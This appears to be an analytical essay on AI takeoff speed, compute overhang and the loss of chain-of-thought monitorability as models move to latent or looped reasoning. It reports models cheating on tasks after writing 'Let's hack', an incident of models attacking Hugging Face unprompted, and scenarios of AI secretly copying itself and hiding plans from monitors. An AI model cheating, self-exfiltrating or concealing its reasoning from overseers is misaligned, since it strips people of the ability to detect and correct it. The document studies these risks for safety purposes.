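The chart plots loss against date, so it cannot separate the effect of larger training runs from that of better methods. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the same data plotted against training compute. If all the models lay on one smooth curve, OpenAI would simply have used more compute, but if the recent ones fell below the old curve, its methods or data would have improved. No change of architecture is known to have caused the acceleration, and gw's account doesn't require one.

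There are also doubts about the measurements. OpenAI changed the way its models divide text into tokens, which may distort comparisons with the oldest models. The held-out text sample is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact. Ord has also objected that recent models train more on code, which would inflate their scores on a test made of code. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* tested this objection on 19 models whose parameters anyone can download. Their losses on code, web text and miscellaneous writing were strongly correlated, and the choice of text made little difference to the results. The objection therefore looks weaker, though OpenAI's models may behave differently.

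The acceleration in loss did not bring a matching jump in measured ability. Epoch AI and METR each combine many test results into a single index of model ability, and neither index changes direction when OpenAI's loss does. According to Techkoll, three METR researchers suggested in a note of 5 December that this may be because models also differ in how well they use a longer answer, so a company can raise its scores through better reasoning without improving pretraining. The share of OpenAI's progress that comes from each source has changed over time. Similarly, large-scale reinforcement learning greatly improved the scores of Anthropic's models but hardly changed their loss.

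That is mildly reassuring about compute overhang, because an abrupt gain in one stage of training may raise overall ability less than one would expect from the loss curve, at least when other stages had been making up for its absence. The reassurance is weaker for a method that improves every stage at once.

### Whether existing chips would suit the new method

The transformer suited the chips of its day very well. AI data centres consist largely of graphics processors (GPUs) and similar chips, which are fast because they do many multiplications in parallel. During training, a transformer can work on every token of a text at once, while an LSTM has to finish one token before it starts the next. The 77-fold gain counts only the number of calculations, so it doesn't include this speed advantage.

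Another method could suit existing chips less well. If the chips run the new method's calculations at $u$ times the speed they reach with the old one, the real gain is $f \times u$. A method that needs 77 times less calculation but runs the chips at a tenth of their usual speed has a real gain of 7.7, equal to about a year and a half of budget growth instead of three years. If $u$ were below 1/77, the method would have no advantage on those chips.

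Nobody can measure how well an unbuilt system would run on existing chips, but some candidates look like better matches than others. Hybrids, text-diffusion models and looped transformers mostly multiply large tables of numbers, as ordinary transformers do, so existing chips should run them well. A planner with a learned world model would also consist of neural networks, but it might have to try out actions one after another, which would leave parallel chips partly idle. If it trained in simulated environments, it could need many ordinary processors too. Symbolic reasoning programs jump between different instructions and scattered pieces of memory, which GPUs handle badly.

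Learning after release would cause a different problem, because data centres save a lot of money by using one frozen set of parameters to answer many customers at once. If each customer's copy learned different things, the chips would have to load and store many sets of parameters, and each copy would cost more to run.

New methods also start without the years of engineering that transformers have had. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attributes some past progress to optimising for a particular combination of chips and model size, and argues that these gains always have a ceiling. A new architecture would start well below its ceiling. Its first versions might run slowly and then speed up considerably as engineers rewrote the software, so a slow prototype would be poor evidence that existing chips don't suit it.

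If existing chips remained badly suited to the new method, the transition would be more gradual. Companies would need to design and make different chips, which takes years and is hard to hide. In the meantime, existing data centres would supply buildings and electricity but little useful computation. The overhang argument is therefore strong for successors that still use large neural networks and fairly weak for symbolic methods. It would also hold for a method that needed so little compute that even badly suited chips were enough, as Byrnes expects of brain-like AGI.

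### Whether developers would have compute to spare

Companies already use their chips to serve customers, run experiments and train the next models, so few chips may be idle when demand is high. In an account of OpenAI, gw assumes that the company had compute available for rapid scaling but gives no figures for how it was using its chips.

The overhang argument doesn't require idle chips, though. A method that is 77 times as efficient can, by definition, match the old method's best model with about 1.3% of the training compute. A large company could find that much without turning away customers. To get the full gain in capability, it would have to use as much compute as it did for its largest training run, but it could use the chips it had reserved for its next language model. If the resulting system could do more valuable work per chip, the company would also have a commercial reason to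 move chips away from older models.

High demand for chips matters more before a company is convinced that the new method is better. If the method's advantage is small in cheap trials but grows with scale, the company has to commit a lot of expensive compute to find out how good it is, while the same chips could be earning money from language models. Companies therefore have the most reason to delay full-scale tests of the methods that could surprise people most.

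## Whether a new kind of AI would pass human level suddenly or gradually

Spare computing power makes a jump in ability possible. How sharp the jump is also depends on how much research separates the first promising version of a new AI from a superhuman one. Byrnes thinks very little does. In *Foom & Doom 1*, published in June 2025, he describes a small team whose system goes from unimpressive to superintelligent within two years, in a world much like today's. By superintelligence he means AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field, even if it starts out ignorant of many of them. His argument has four steps:

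1. The human brain shows that a fairly simple, very powerful learning method exists, and nobody has discovered it yet.
2. The method would need about a thousandth of the compute that developers used to train language models in 2022.
3. Once a system of this kind does anything impressive, 0 to 30 person-years of research would make it superintelligent.
4. The change would therefore take zero to two years, probably with no earlier version in public use.

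Most people who expect a sudden rise think AI will bring it about by improving itself. Byrnes doesn't need that assumption, and he explains why with a rough formula from the philosopher Nick Bostrom:

$$\text{rate of improvement} = \frac{\text{effort spent on improving the AI}}{\text{difficulty of improving it}}$$

Forecasters who focus on language models tend to expect the difficulty to be high and rising, so they predict a fast rise only if AI systems supply more and more of the effort. Byrnes expects the difficulty to be low once researchers have the right method, so human effort is enough: 15 people could do thirty person-years of work in two years. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which language models automate AI research, puts millions of person-years of work between the same two points. Byrnes agrees that his AI could also improve itself, but he thinks that by the time it was good at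 AI research it would be good at nearly everything else, so self-improvement would shorten only the last part of the rise.

### Whether the method exists and is simple

Byrnes points to the cortex, the outer part of the brain, which has about 100 million repeating units with roughly six layers each. He regards it as more or less one learning algorithm, which starts out random and learns everything from vision to physics. The plan for the whole brain has to fit in the genome, and evolution had little time to change that plan after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Yet people invented farming, computers and rockets with a brain that did not evolve for any of them.

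Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, is known for objecting that somebody would already have found such a valuable method. Byrnes's main answer is that people have spent decades and billions of dollars trying to work out how the brain learns and still don't know, so at least one important method remains undiscovered.

Its simplicity is less clear. In a comment under the essay, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt writes that the brain looks far more complex to him than a language model. He adds that a simple core would not guarantee quick progress, since a 30-page guide could explain much of how modern language models work, yet they took years of research to develop. Another commenter points out that several rivals to the transformer, including Mamba, match it without doing much better, which suggests that learning methods share a bottleneck and that most gains come from scale.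 But those rivals change the network's layers and keep the same training method, so they provide little evidence about a system that learns differently.

### How much compute the first version would need

OpenAI trained GPT-4 with about $2\times10^{25}$ FLOP, mostly in 2022, so the thousandth of that which Byrnes proposes is $2\times10^{22}$. Ten of Nvidia's H100 chips could do that in about three weeks at full speed, which roughly fits his guess that training from scratch to adult human level would take a couple of weeks. He bases the figure on his views of what the brain computes. Another estimate in the comments is that a human lifetime's worth of compute is roughly $3\times10^{23}$ FLOP, 15 times as much, and would cost about $200,000. Byrnes's number is therefore low but not absurd, at least for a finished version of the method.

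Greenblatt objects that the early, unfinished versions would need far more compute. He expects one to need perhaps a thousand times as much as a human lifetime. On the estimate above, that is $3\times10^{26}$ FLOP, about as much as the largest language-model training runs of 2025. Only big companies could afford it at first, and the method would become cheaper over years. Greenblatt expects somebody to use a big computing cluster to automate large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming computer.

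He gave about a 3% chance to Byrnes's full scenario, in which a team with fewer than 32 H100s takes its AI from unimpressive to superintelligent in under two weeks. This is stricter than Byrnes needs, since he allows up to two years. Greenblatt gave about a 10% chance that a sudden advance worth at least two years of normal progress would arrive before AI can fully automate AI research.

### From the first impressive result to superintelligence

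Byrnes thinks language models get nearly all their power from imitating human text. This gives them strong abilities early on but also limits them, because it is unclear how imitation could take them far beyond what people already know. Brain-like AGI would not have this head start. Byrnes compares it to AlphaZero, a DeepMind program from 2017 that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, without any human games to copy. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled human takes a lot of work, but making it strongly superhuman then takes little more than further training. Byrnes also contrasts language models with the children who created Nicaraguan Sign Language without a grammatical language to learn from, since a language model trained on data with no grammatical language would not invent one.

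On this view, anything that could stop brain-like AGI from becoming superintelligent would also have stopped it from becoming impressive. The bar for "impressive" is high because language models can already do a great deal, and the new system would have to do things they cannot. Progress could be slow for decades before the system reaches that bar. Byrnes's estimate of 0 to 30 person-years covers only the period after that, which makes it more plausible than it first sounds.

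Christiano's other main objection is that weaker versions would come first. AI has obvious advantages over people, such as more artificial neurons, higher speed and copies that share what they learn. Developers would use these before reaching human level to make up for whatever the system still lacked, so they would have useful but mediocre AI for some time. He expects world output to double over four years before it first doubles in one. Even the slower doubling means growth of 19% a year, compared with about 3% now. In their 2021 debate, Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed Christiano's claim that a slower takeoff means faster progress, because weaker AI would start transforming the world sooner.

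Byrnes replies that progress would be gradual only if AI that was already good enough to impress people still needed hundreds of person-years of work to reach superintelligence. He can't think of anything that would make it take that long. He adds that if researchers got stuck, they could search some 100,000 neuroscience papers for the tricks the brain uses.

The comments under *Foom & Doom 1* give two reasons why progress might be gradual. Greenblatt suggests that the AI might first work using a thousand times as much compute as the brain, and that reducing this would take a long time. Another commenter suggests that the brain's method may consist of, say, 20 separate innovations. Evolution keeps only changes that help straight away, so each innovation should be useful without the rest. Researchers who had found half of them might have an AI that was very expensive, or only as capable as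 an unskilled worker. A further reply objects that people need not discover the innovations in the order that evolution did, just as someone who rebuilds a steam engine piece by piece may find that it runs only when the last piece is in place.

According to Greenblatt, one version of AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's immediate predecessor, went from about the level of the world's thousandth-best Go player to somewhat above the best between hours 15 and 40 of a single training run. This supports Byrnes's view. But before that, Go and chess programs had taken many years to get through the human range, and Greenblatt believes that the original AlphaGo, which began by imitating human games, improved more slowly with compute.

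He measures skill in standard deviations (SDs), a unit of how widely players differ. A skilled player is about 2 SDs above the median and a strongly superhuman program about 7.5, a distance of 5.5. If each tenfold increase in compute adds $r$ SDs, crossing that distance multiplies the compute by

$$10^{\,5.5/r}$$

Greenblatt puts $r$ at 2 to 4 for AlphaZero, so he estimates that the crossing would take 30 to 300 times more compute. For AI that matches top humans in general, he expects an $r$ of about 1.2, which gives a factor of roughly 38,000. If growing budgets and better methods together keep producing an 11.6-fold gain each year, as they have recently, a 30-fold gain would take about 1.4 years, a 300-fold gain 2.3 years, and a 38,000-fold gain more than four years.

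These times apply only if the first human-level version already uses the largest computers available. If it ran on ten H100s, as Byrnes expects, 38,000 times as much compute would take 380,000 chips, and the biggest AI companies already have that many. The AI could then pass human level quickly, even with Greenblatt's slow returns. So the amount of compute the first version needs matters at least as much as how steeply ability rises.

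Board games are also especially well suited to this kind of learning, because a program can play millions of games quickly and the rules determine who won. An AI learning to run a company gets slower and less clear feedback, and it cannot copy the real economy to practise on. These delays could be the slow step that Byrnes asks for, at least in fields where simulation is poor.

### Mixing the new method with language models

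Greenblatt expects companies to combine early versions of a new kind of AI with language models rather than wait for a complete system, so that progress would continue along existing trends, perhaps faster. People learn with little direct imitation, but he thinks even a brain-like system would do better after $10^{26}$ FLOP of training to imitate the best data.

Byrnes doubts it. He thinks a human mind would learn less if engineers gave it an automatic habit of repeating what it hears. A language model that has seen a phrase in some context during pretraining will start producing it in that context, whereas a person who hears a puzzling remark asks what it means. Byrnes agrees that predicting what others will say is helpful, and objects only to turning those predictions directly into actions. He also thinks language-model researchers already know about the other useful parts of the brain's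 method.

Greenblatt answers that the brain's algorithm doesn't have to be able to use imitation data itself, as long as engineers can find some way to use the data. This seems right to me as an engineering matter, and companies that have invested heavily in language models have strong reasons to try. For instance, a brain-like system could get facts or code from a language model without copying the model's behavior.

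Hybrids would not guarantee a gradual change, though. If language models lacked only one crucial ability, the first hybrid to have it would also have their enormous knowledge and speed, and might be superhuman from the start. Hybrids would make the change gradual if partial versions of the missing ability were useful. For example, a poor memory is better than none.

### What past technologies suggest

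The research group AI Impacts looked for sudden jumps in the history of technology. It measured each jump by how many years early the new record came:

$$\text{jump} = \frac{\text{new record} - \text{old record}}{\text{past progress per year}} - \text{years since the old record}$$

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last updated in 2020, looks for sudden jumps in 38 trends and measures each jump by how many years ahead of the earlier trend it was. If a record stood at 600, had been rising by 2 a year and reached 800 five years later, the jump was 95 years, because 100 years of progress took only five. Twelve of the trends, or 32%, had at least one jump of more than a century that clearly broke with the earlier trend. The researchers mostly picked trends that they suspected of jumping, so they treat 32% as an upper limit. *A prior for technological discontinuities*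 separately counts big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies. Perhaps four of those 12, or 8% of the 50, would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard.

Nuclear weapons are the most striking case of a sudden jump. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to twice as powerful. The first atomic bombs were about 4,500 times as powerful, a jump equal to some 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. Grace (2020) notes in *Discontinuous progress in history* that they drew on a newly discovered physical process and needed a critical mass to work at all. A shift to AI that gets its abilities from reward and planning would be similar if Byrnes is right that it would open up a new source of intelligence. But nuclear weapons also took a vast government project, and they were not clearly cheaper for the same explosive power.

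The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, is a closer match for Byrnes's high bar. Aeroplanes had been getting faster and flying further since 1903, but they could not affect the record for crossing the ocean until they could fly about 1,600 miles. Then the record jumped by about 350 years' worth of progress. Someone who followed aeroplanes, and not just ocean crossings, could have seen the jump coming. Brain-like AGI might likewise improve steadily for years before it could do anything that language models couldn't.

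The AI cases in the survey were smoother. Ratings of the best chess programs, which relied heavily on planning, never jumped by more than ten years' worth of progress between 1984 and 2018. AlexNet, the neural network that helped set off the deep learning boom in 2012, was only a few years ahead of the trend in image recognition, although that trend was just two years old. Grace also found that particular features of products, such as the size of ships, jumped far more often than other measures. General intelligence is closer to overall performance than to a single feature, which favours gradual change. But nearly all the sharp changes in growth rate she identified came with a jump, so a new paradigm that started abruptly might keep improving unusually fast.

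### How transformers and reasoning models arrived

The transformer is an example of new layers with the same training method. Researchers had been adding attention to recurrent networks for several years before "Attention Is All You Need" showed in 2017 that a model could work without the recurrent part. The transformer's large efficiency advantage over LSTMs then grew as developers built bigger models. Both the idea and its benefits came in stages, though a company with today's data centres could have gained the benefits faster.

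Reasoning models are a closer example of a shift towards AI that gets its abilities from reward. People were already prompting language models to reason step by step in 2022. OpenAI had a prototype trained to do so by late 2023 and released its first such model, o1, in 2024. Other developers followed within months. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) treats reasoning as a second technology that became the main source of growth when progress in the underlying models slowed. If so, a substantial change in training kept the overall trend going, which is how Greenblatt expects new methods to arrive. But reasoning models still began with imitation, so they only partly test Byrnes's claim. The 2026 paper also suggests that reasoning might soon level off, but METR's more recent measurements indicate that it hasn't so far.

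Particular skills can improve suddenly even when overall progress is smooth. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), models became much better at adding large numbers as soon as people prompted them to work step by step. A dangerous skill could appear in the same way.

No leading model has yet made either of the other two changes, to reasoning outside words or to lasting learning after release. The history of language models therefore gives little direct evidence of how abruptly either would raise ability.

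Byrnes reads that history as support for a sudden rise. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, from February 2026, he argues that improvements to the core learning algorithm after the transformer added up to less than tenfold between 2018 and 2026, or about 30% a year. Much of the remaining progress came from better data, from ways to handle longer texts and from fitting software to particular chips. As a check, he looks at nanochat, a small model that matches OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019 but costs $73 to train, compared with $43,000. He suggests how the roughly 600-fold saving might break down:

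| Source of the saving | Factor |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 |
| Better learning algorithm | 5 |
| Software fitted to the hardware | 2.5 |
| Better data | 8 |

If researchers usually get close to the best possible efficiency soon after finding the right approach, a new paradigm would not be slowed by a long series of further improvements. Christiano himself wrote something similar in 2018, when he guessed that 20 good graduate students from 1990, given the hardware, data and other tools of 2017, could nearly match the AI of 2017 in three years. That is 60 person-years, close to Byrnes's upper figure.

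Critics in the comments think Byrnes's estimate is too low. One lists about 15 newer techniques that his main source, the study by Gundlach and colleagues, did not test, and says that one of them alone, an optimiser called Muon, gives a twofold gain. Another says that reinforcement learning made tasks possible that earlier models could not do at all, which a measure of efficiency may miss. A third notes that methods that help only at scale can go undetected in small experiments. Byrnes raised his estimate to tenfold after early comments. Patel and Han measured a modest gain from model changes, which is consistent with that estimate.

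Even if his count is right, Byrnes must also assume that brain-like AGI would need little data or compute to conclude that the rise would be sudden, since data and compute made language models improve over years. One commenter draws the opposite conclusion, arguing that if better algorithms bring only modest gains, AI that automates AI research will soon run out of easy improvements and need more chips to progress further.

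The evidence therefore favours gradual change for new layers and for hybrids with language models. For brain-like AGI, the evidence for either gradual or sudden change is much weaker. Byrnes's two-year timeline is possible, but it depends on the first version being cheap and on no step being slow, and he has not shown either.

### Warning, testing and correction

Sarma and colleagues describe gradual change as a path from human-level to far superhuman AI that takes years, which leaves time to observe progress and develop safety measures. Change can be gradual even if AGI arrives soon. Developers could find bad behaviour in weak systems, correct it and check whether the correction still worked in the next version. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes the current trend in language models as steady enough for institutions to plan around.

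Gradual change can still be dangerous. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines a gap between what AI can do and what people can control:

$$G(t) = C_{\text{AI}}(t) - C_{\text{control}}(t)$$

If AI's abilities grow faster than people's means of controlling them, the gap between the two widens even if the growth is smooth. Progress may also look gradual only to people inside a company. Sarma and colleagues warn that the acceleration could happen in laboratories before AI has much effect on the economy, and outsiders might then see only the result.

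If AI passed human level suddenly, developers would have tested only systems too weak to be dangerous, and would perhaps have only one chance to get the strong system right. Byrnes expects little public use of the new AI before that point, because a project that needs few chips needs little revenue, and its engineers would rather improve the next version than sell the current one. That sounds more plausible for a small, patient laboratory than for a large company with shareholders. Byrnes thinks a team with a clear lead and good secrecy could slow down on purpose, but that this would add months at best.

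The usual indicators would not help much in that case. AI Impacts' *The Biggest Technological Leaps* explains that automation rates and performance trends are much more informative about AI that arrives gradually than about AI that arrives abruptly. The Atlantic flight is a reason to watch the candidate methods themselves, long before they can compete with language models. Researchers could measure how much skill a system that learns without imitation gains from each tenfold increase in compute, on tasks less tidy than board games. A gain of 4 standard deviations would suggest that the system would pass through the human range quickly. A gain of 1 would suggest a slow passage, unless the system started on very few chips. Researchers could also check whether parts of the new method improve language models when engineers add them one at a time.

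If people paid to use an expensive, mediocre brain-like system, that would be strong evidence for gradual change. A sudden rise might come without a comparable sign. Byrnes expects the method to stay obscure until the last two years, but a method that would never work would be just as obscure.

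## Reading an AI's reasoning when it is no longer written in words

A gradual change gives developers time to correct bad behaviour in early systems, but only if they can detect it. In language models, the chain of thought is one of the best places to look. Developers often use a second model as a monitor to read what the first one writes and flag anything suspicious, so that software can block the action or a person can review it.

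Written reasoning also helps people investigate an incident after it happens. In July 2026, several of OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face on their own. *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* (Kahn, 2026) cites the policy researcher Peter Wildeford, who said that reading the models' chains of thought was one of the only ways to piece together what had happened. An AI that reasoned entirely in internal numbers would leave investigators no chain of thought to read.

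### Why a transformer has to write long reasoning down

Information in a transformer moves up from each layer to the next and forward from each token to later ones, but never back down. A result computed in layer 60 can directly affect only layers 61 and above, for that token and later ones. To use the result in a lower layer, the model has to finish its pass, write a token and take that token as new input.

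This limits how much the model can work out before it writes something. Suppose a problem takes $k$ steps, each of which depends on the one before, and each of the model's $D$ layers can do one step. Then the model must write at least

$$\left\lceil \frac{k}{D} \right\rceil - 1$$

tokens along the way. A model with 100 layers would need at least nine tokens for a 1,000-step problem. Real models write far more, partly because nine tokens can carry very little information.

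The limit shows only that the model must write something, which might be gibberish. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) adds that people can normally read what the model writes, because pretraining on human text gives it a strong tendency to use words in their ordinary senses. Developers also usually reward only the final answer during reinforcement learning, so training puts little pressure on the model to make its intermediate text look good. Models have often written remarks such as "Let's hack" before cheating on a task.

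The case for monitoring is that the most serious harms, such as an AI secretly copying itself to another computer, require long planning. A transformer cannot plan at length without writing, and people can read what it writes, so a monitor has a chance to catch the plan. Korbak and colleagues claim no more than a chance. Some harmful actions need little reasoning, especially once people trust AI with important jobs, and a model might write down only the harmless parts of its reasoning. On easy tasks, the model may explain itself only out of habit and could stop doing so.

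They list four developments that could make written reasoning less useful:

- More reinforcement learning could make the text drift away from ordinary language, since the model would depend less on human data.
- Developers could reward the reasoning itself, for example for being short or polite, so that it no longer reflects how the model reaches its answers.
- Training that rewards good-looking answers could have the same effect indirectly, because the same parameters produce the reasoning and the answer.
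- New architectures could carry out long reasoning in internal numbers.

Only the last requires a change of architecture.

### How readable written reasoning was in 2025

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) splits readability into two scores from 0 to 4. Legibility measures whether the user can follow the reasoning, and coverage measures whether the text contains every step the user would need to reach the same answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model, graded the reasoning only for correct answers to difficult questions, where the model being tested probably needed its written reasoning.

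To test the grader, they damaged good reasoning on purpose. When they encoded the text or rewrote it in an invented language, legibility fell to between 0 and 50% of the maximum. When they removed important steps, coverage fell but legibility often stayed high. They then graded five models, with scores shown here as percentages of the maximum:

| Model | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 99.4% |
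| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.9% | 97.9% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 99.7% | 96.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.2% | 98.1% |
| Qwen3 235B | 97.3% | 95.3% |

These scores are high. The most common faults were repetitive or convoluted passages and missing calculations, and DeepSeek-R1 sometimes switched to Chinese. But the scores measure how models write by default, when they are under no pressure to hide anything. They also don't show whether the written steps produced the answer, because nobody can read a model's internal computation well enough to compare it with those steps.

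The method would also give an early warning about a new architecture, because a model that answered hard questions correctly without writing any of its reasoning would score 0 for coverage.

### How latent reasoning works

An ordinary language model and a latent-reasoning model start in the same way and differ in what they feed back:

1. The model passes the question through its layers and ends with a list of numbers for the latest position.
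2. An ordinary model turns this list into probabilities and picks one token. Its next input is the standard list of numbers for that token, so everything else in the original list fails to make the trip back to the first layer.
3. A latent-reasoning model doesn't pick a token. It feeds the original list, or something computed from it, back in.
4. It repeats this as often as its design allows, and then writes an answer.

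The list can hold much more information than a token. A vocabulary of 131,072 tokens offers $2^{17}$ choices, so one token carries at most 17 bits. A list of 8,192 numbers of 16 bits each holds 131,072 bits, about 7,700 times as much.

The usable difference is far smaller. Many of the numbers rise and fall together, later layers cannot distinguish very similar values, and the model has to learn in training how to use the extra capacity. If only a tenth of the numbers varied independently, and the network could distinguish four levels of each, the list would carry about 1,640 bits. That is still as much as 96 tokens could carry at most, and real tokens carry less because they are partly predictable. For example, a token that the model gave a probability of one half carries only one bit.

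A developer can record these numbers as easily as text, but they are hard to interpret because nothing requires the model to arrange them in a way that people understand.

Looped transformers do a limited amount of this. If a model has 100 layers and runs 40 of them three times, each token gets $60 + 3 \times 40 = 180$ layers' worth of computation. The 1,000-step problem then needs at least five written tokens instead of nine, and with enough loops it needs none.

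Text-diffusion models are harder to classify. Some pass only a partly completed text from one step to the next, so everything that carries over is visible to a monitor. But such a model may fill in its conclusion before the argument for it. If a diffusion model instead passes on scrambled numbers, monitoring it poses the same difficulty as monitoring latent reasoning.

### A looped model from a leading developer

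No leading developer is known to have released a model that reasons entirely in internal numbers, but OpenAI has taken a small step in that direction. In early September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that the company had used looping, also known as recurrent depth, in its new model GPT-6 Astra. According to Kahn, OpenAI used it in only part of the model, and the method can reduce the computing power needed for each prompt.

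Many safety researchers were alarmed. Ryan Greenblatt wrote that, if true, this "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date" (quoted in Hashim, 2026, *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*; "neuralese" is a nickname for reasoning in internal numbers). Pachocki replied that the depth of OpenAI's current models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Depth, the $D$ in the formula above, is how much computation a model can do in sequence before it must write something. If Astra's $D$ is at most twice GPT-4's, Astra still has to write down most long reasoning.

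This answered the more extreme fears, but several of the critics Kahn spoke to were less worried about Astra than about other companies copying its method and using far more of it. Pachocki's figure compares Astra with GPT-4, which dates from 2023, so outsiders can't use it to work out how much deeper Astra is than the model it replaced.

Two groups measured how well Astra solves problems without writing out its reasoning. Both estimated its time horizon, which is roughly how long a skilled person would take to solve the hardest problems the model can manage. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, found that Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models AISI had tested before was about six minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report. *Estimating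 GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, which used a wider range of tasks, puts the figure at probably 15 to 40 minutes, though it could be as low as eight or as high as 60. The same group had earlier forecast a horizon of seven minutes by 2028.

The estimates are rough. Astra solved nearly everything in the second test, so its limit is hard to find. AISI also warned that Astra might have seen in training some of the problems used for an earlier estimate of 30 minutes. Even so, two separate tests suggest a large jump.

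### Whether the architecture is to blame

In a passage of Astra's model card quoted by The Stack, OpenAI acknowledges a "substantial decrease" in how well people can monitor the model through its chain of thought. The company attributes the decrease to the model's greater ability and thinks its loops had little to do with it.

There is evidence for other causes. Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, studied what a model can do without writing and how much it can control what it writes. Models with lower pretraining loss or some changes of architecture reasoned better without words. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase a model's control over its written reasoning. Pachocki also names better pretraining as one reason recent models can do much more without written reasoning, so it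 may account for part of Astra's jump.

Earlier results had been more reassuring. *Monitoring Monitorability*, also from OpenAI, scored each monitor by multiplying the share of bad behaviour it catches by the share of good behaviour it lets through. A monitor that catches 90% and clears 95% would score 0.855. The paper found that longer reasoning was easier to monitor and that reinforcement learning did not noticeably make monitoring harder. In March 2026 OpenAI still found that models struggled to control their chains of thought. Astra has much more control, and unlike earlier models, it gained this control during reinforcement learning.

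The blog post *Astra is hard to monitor* doubts that general progress fully explains how well Astra performs without written reasoning. Its author estimates that the trend in ability would have given Astra a time horizon of five to nine minutes without written reasoning, well short of AISI's first estimate of 30 minutes. Looping and accidental changes in training may also have contributed. The author hopes that OpenAI is wrong, because a company can undo a choice of architecture, whereas a decline in monitorability that comes with intelligence itself would affect every developer.

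Astra improved greatly on problems that require several steps in a row. Extra depth should help with such problems, but better training can also teach a model to fit more useful steps into the same number of layers. OpenAI could distinguish between the two explanations by training otherwise identical models with and without loops and publishing the results.

The decline extends beyond one company. Google DeepMind acknowledged that its Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than earlier versions, according to 凤凰网科技. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) finds that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI expected. AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly for misbehaviour that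 needs long reasoning or is hard to conceal, but it sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

Part of the loss of readable reasoning that pessimists expect from a new architecture is already happening, so not all of it should be attributed to the change. Architecture still determines how much people could lose. Training can help an ordinary transformer do more in each pass, but it cannot add layers to the pass. A design that could loop indefinitely would not have this limit, so it might never need to write down a plan, however long.

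A monitor could still watch the AI's actions. OpenAI's tests of Astra included monitors that saw only actions, and these reportedly worked better than they had with earlier models. But actions reveal less than written reasoning does about why a system did something, and sometimes they reveal a plan only after the first harmful step.

### Ways to keep the reasoning readable

*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (Schulz, 2025) suggests that when a model reasons in numbers, a separate AI might translate that reasoning into words, which a monitor could then read. This is a research proposal, and there is no evidence yet that it would work on a powerful model.

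The main problem would be checking the translator, which might produce fluent sentences that have little to do with the numbers. Korbak and colleagues propose testing ordinary chains of thought by changing part of the reasoning and seeing whether the answer changes. Researchers could likewise alter the internal numbers and check whether the translation correctly predicts what the system does next. Other ways of reading internal numbers, such as splitting them into simpler parts, might provide another check.

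Another reply is to train systems to report their reasoning. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), for which AISI researchers interviewed 25 experts, describes training systems for oversight as promising but at an early stage. The danger is that a system rewarded for good reports learns to write reports that only look good. OpenAI accidentally rewarded or penalised the chains of thought of several models in training, and concluded that this had probably done little harm. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* judged that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra worry. This is reassuring about small accidents, but much less so about deliberate, large-scale training. Astra also did not become easier to monitor when OpenAI's testers asked it to, so simple instructions may not be enough.

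Developers could also keep using models that write out more of their reasoning. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one and be easier to monitor, but it costs more to run. If only one company paid this extra cost, it would be at a disadvantage, so many researchers want developers to agree on a common limit.

Korbak and colleagues took a first step in 2025 by asking developers to measure monitorability, publish the results and consider them before adopting a new architecture. The group came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, and included Pachocki, as Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*. OpenAI published its measurements for Astra, including the bad ones. It has also promised not to accept further losses of monitorability "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that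 its models have good aims, but has not named the limit. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Pachocki calls for mandatory safety standards that outside auditors or governments could enforce.

Incentives could push developers toward readable reasoning or away from it. Looping saves money, and *Loss of Oversight* reports that experts disagree over whether latent reasoning will become the norm. Micah Carroll of OpenAI expects monitoring to become a bottleneck for responsible developers, because the same small flaw in a model's aims does more damage as the model becomes more capable. Readable reasoning would also have commercial value if customers refused to give important work to systems they couldn't check. But a company might lose those customers only after something had gone wrong.

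A workable agreement would probably need a numerical limit, such as a maximum amount of computation between written tokens, and outsiders with enough access to verify it. Such an agreement would suit looped transformers and other successors that still use language, but it would do little for a system like AlphaZero, which takes in board positions, puts out moves, and has no chain of thought to preserve. Schulz notes that if a design of that sort replaced today's reasoning models, safety researchers would have to use other methods altogether.

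## Whether tools for looking inside models carry over to new architectures

If a system has no chain of thought, developers have to look for its plans in its internal numbers. Researchers already have methods for this, called interpretability, but they built most of them on transformers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists as an open problem whether these methods are specific to transformers or would work on neural networks in general. So far the answer varies by method, because some need only a list of numbers and others depend on how the model's parts are connected.

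### What each method needs

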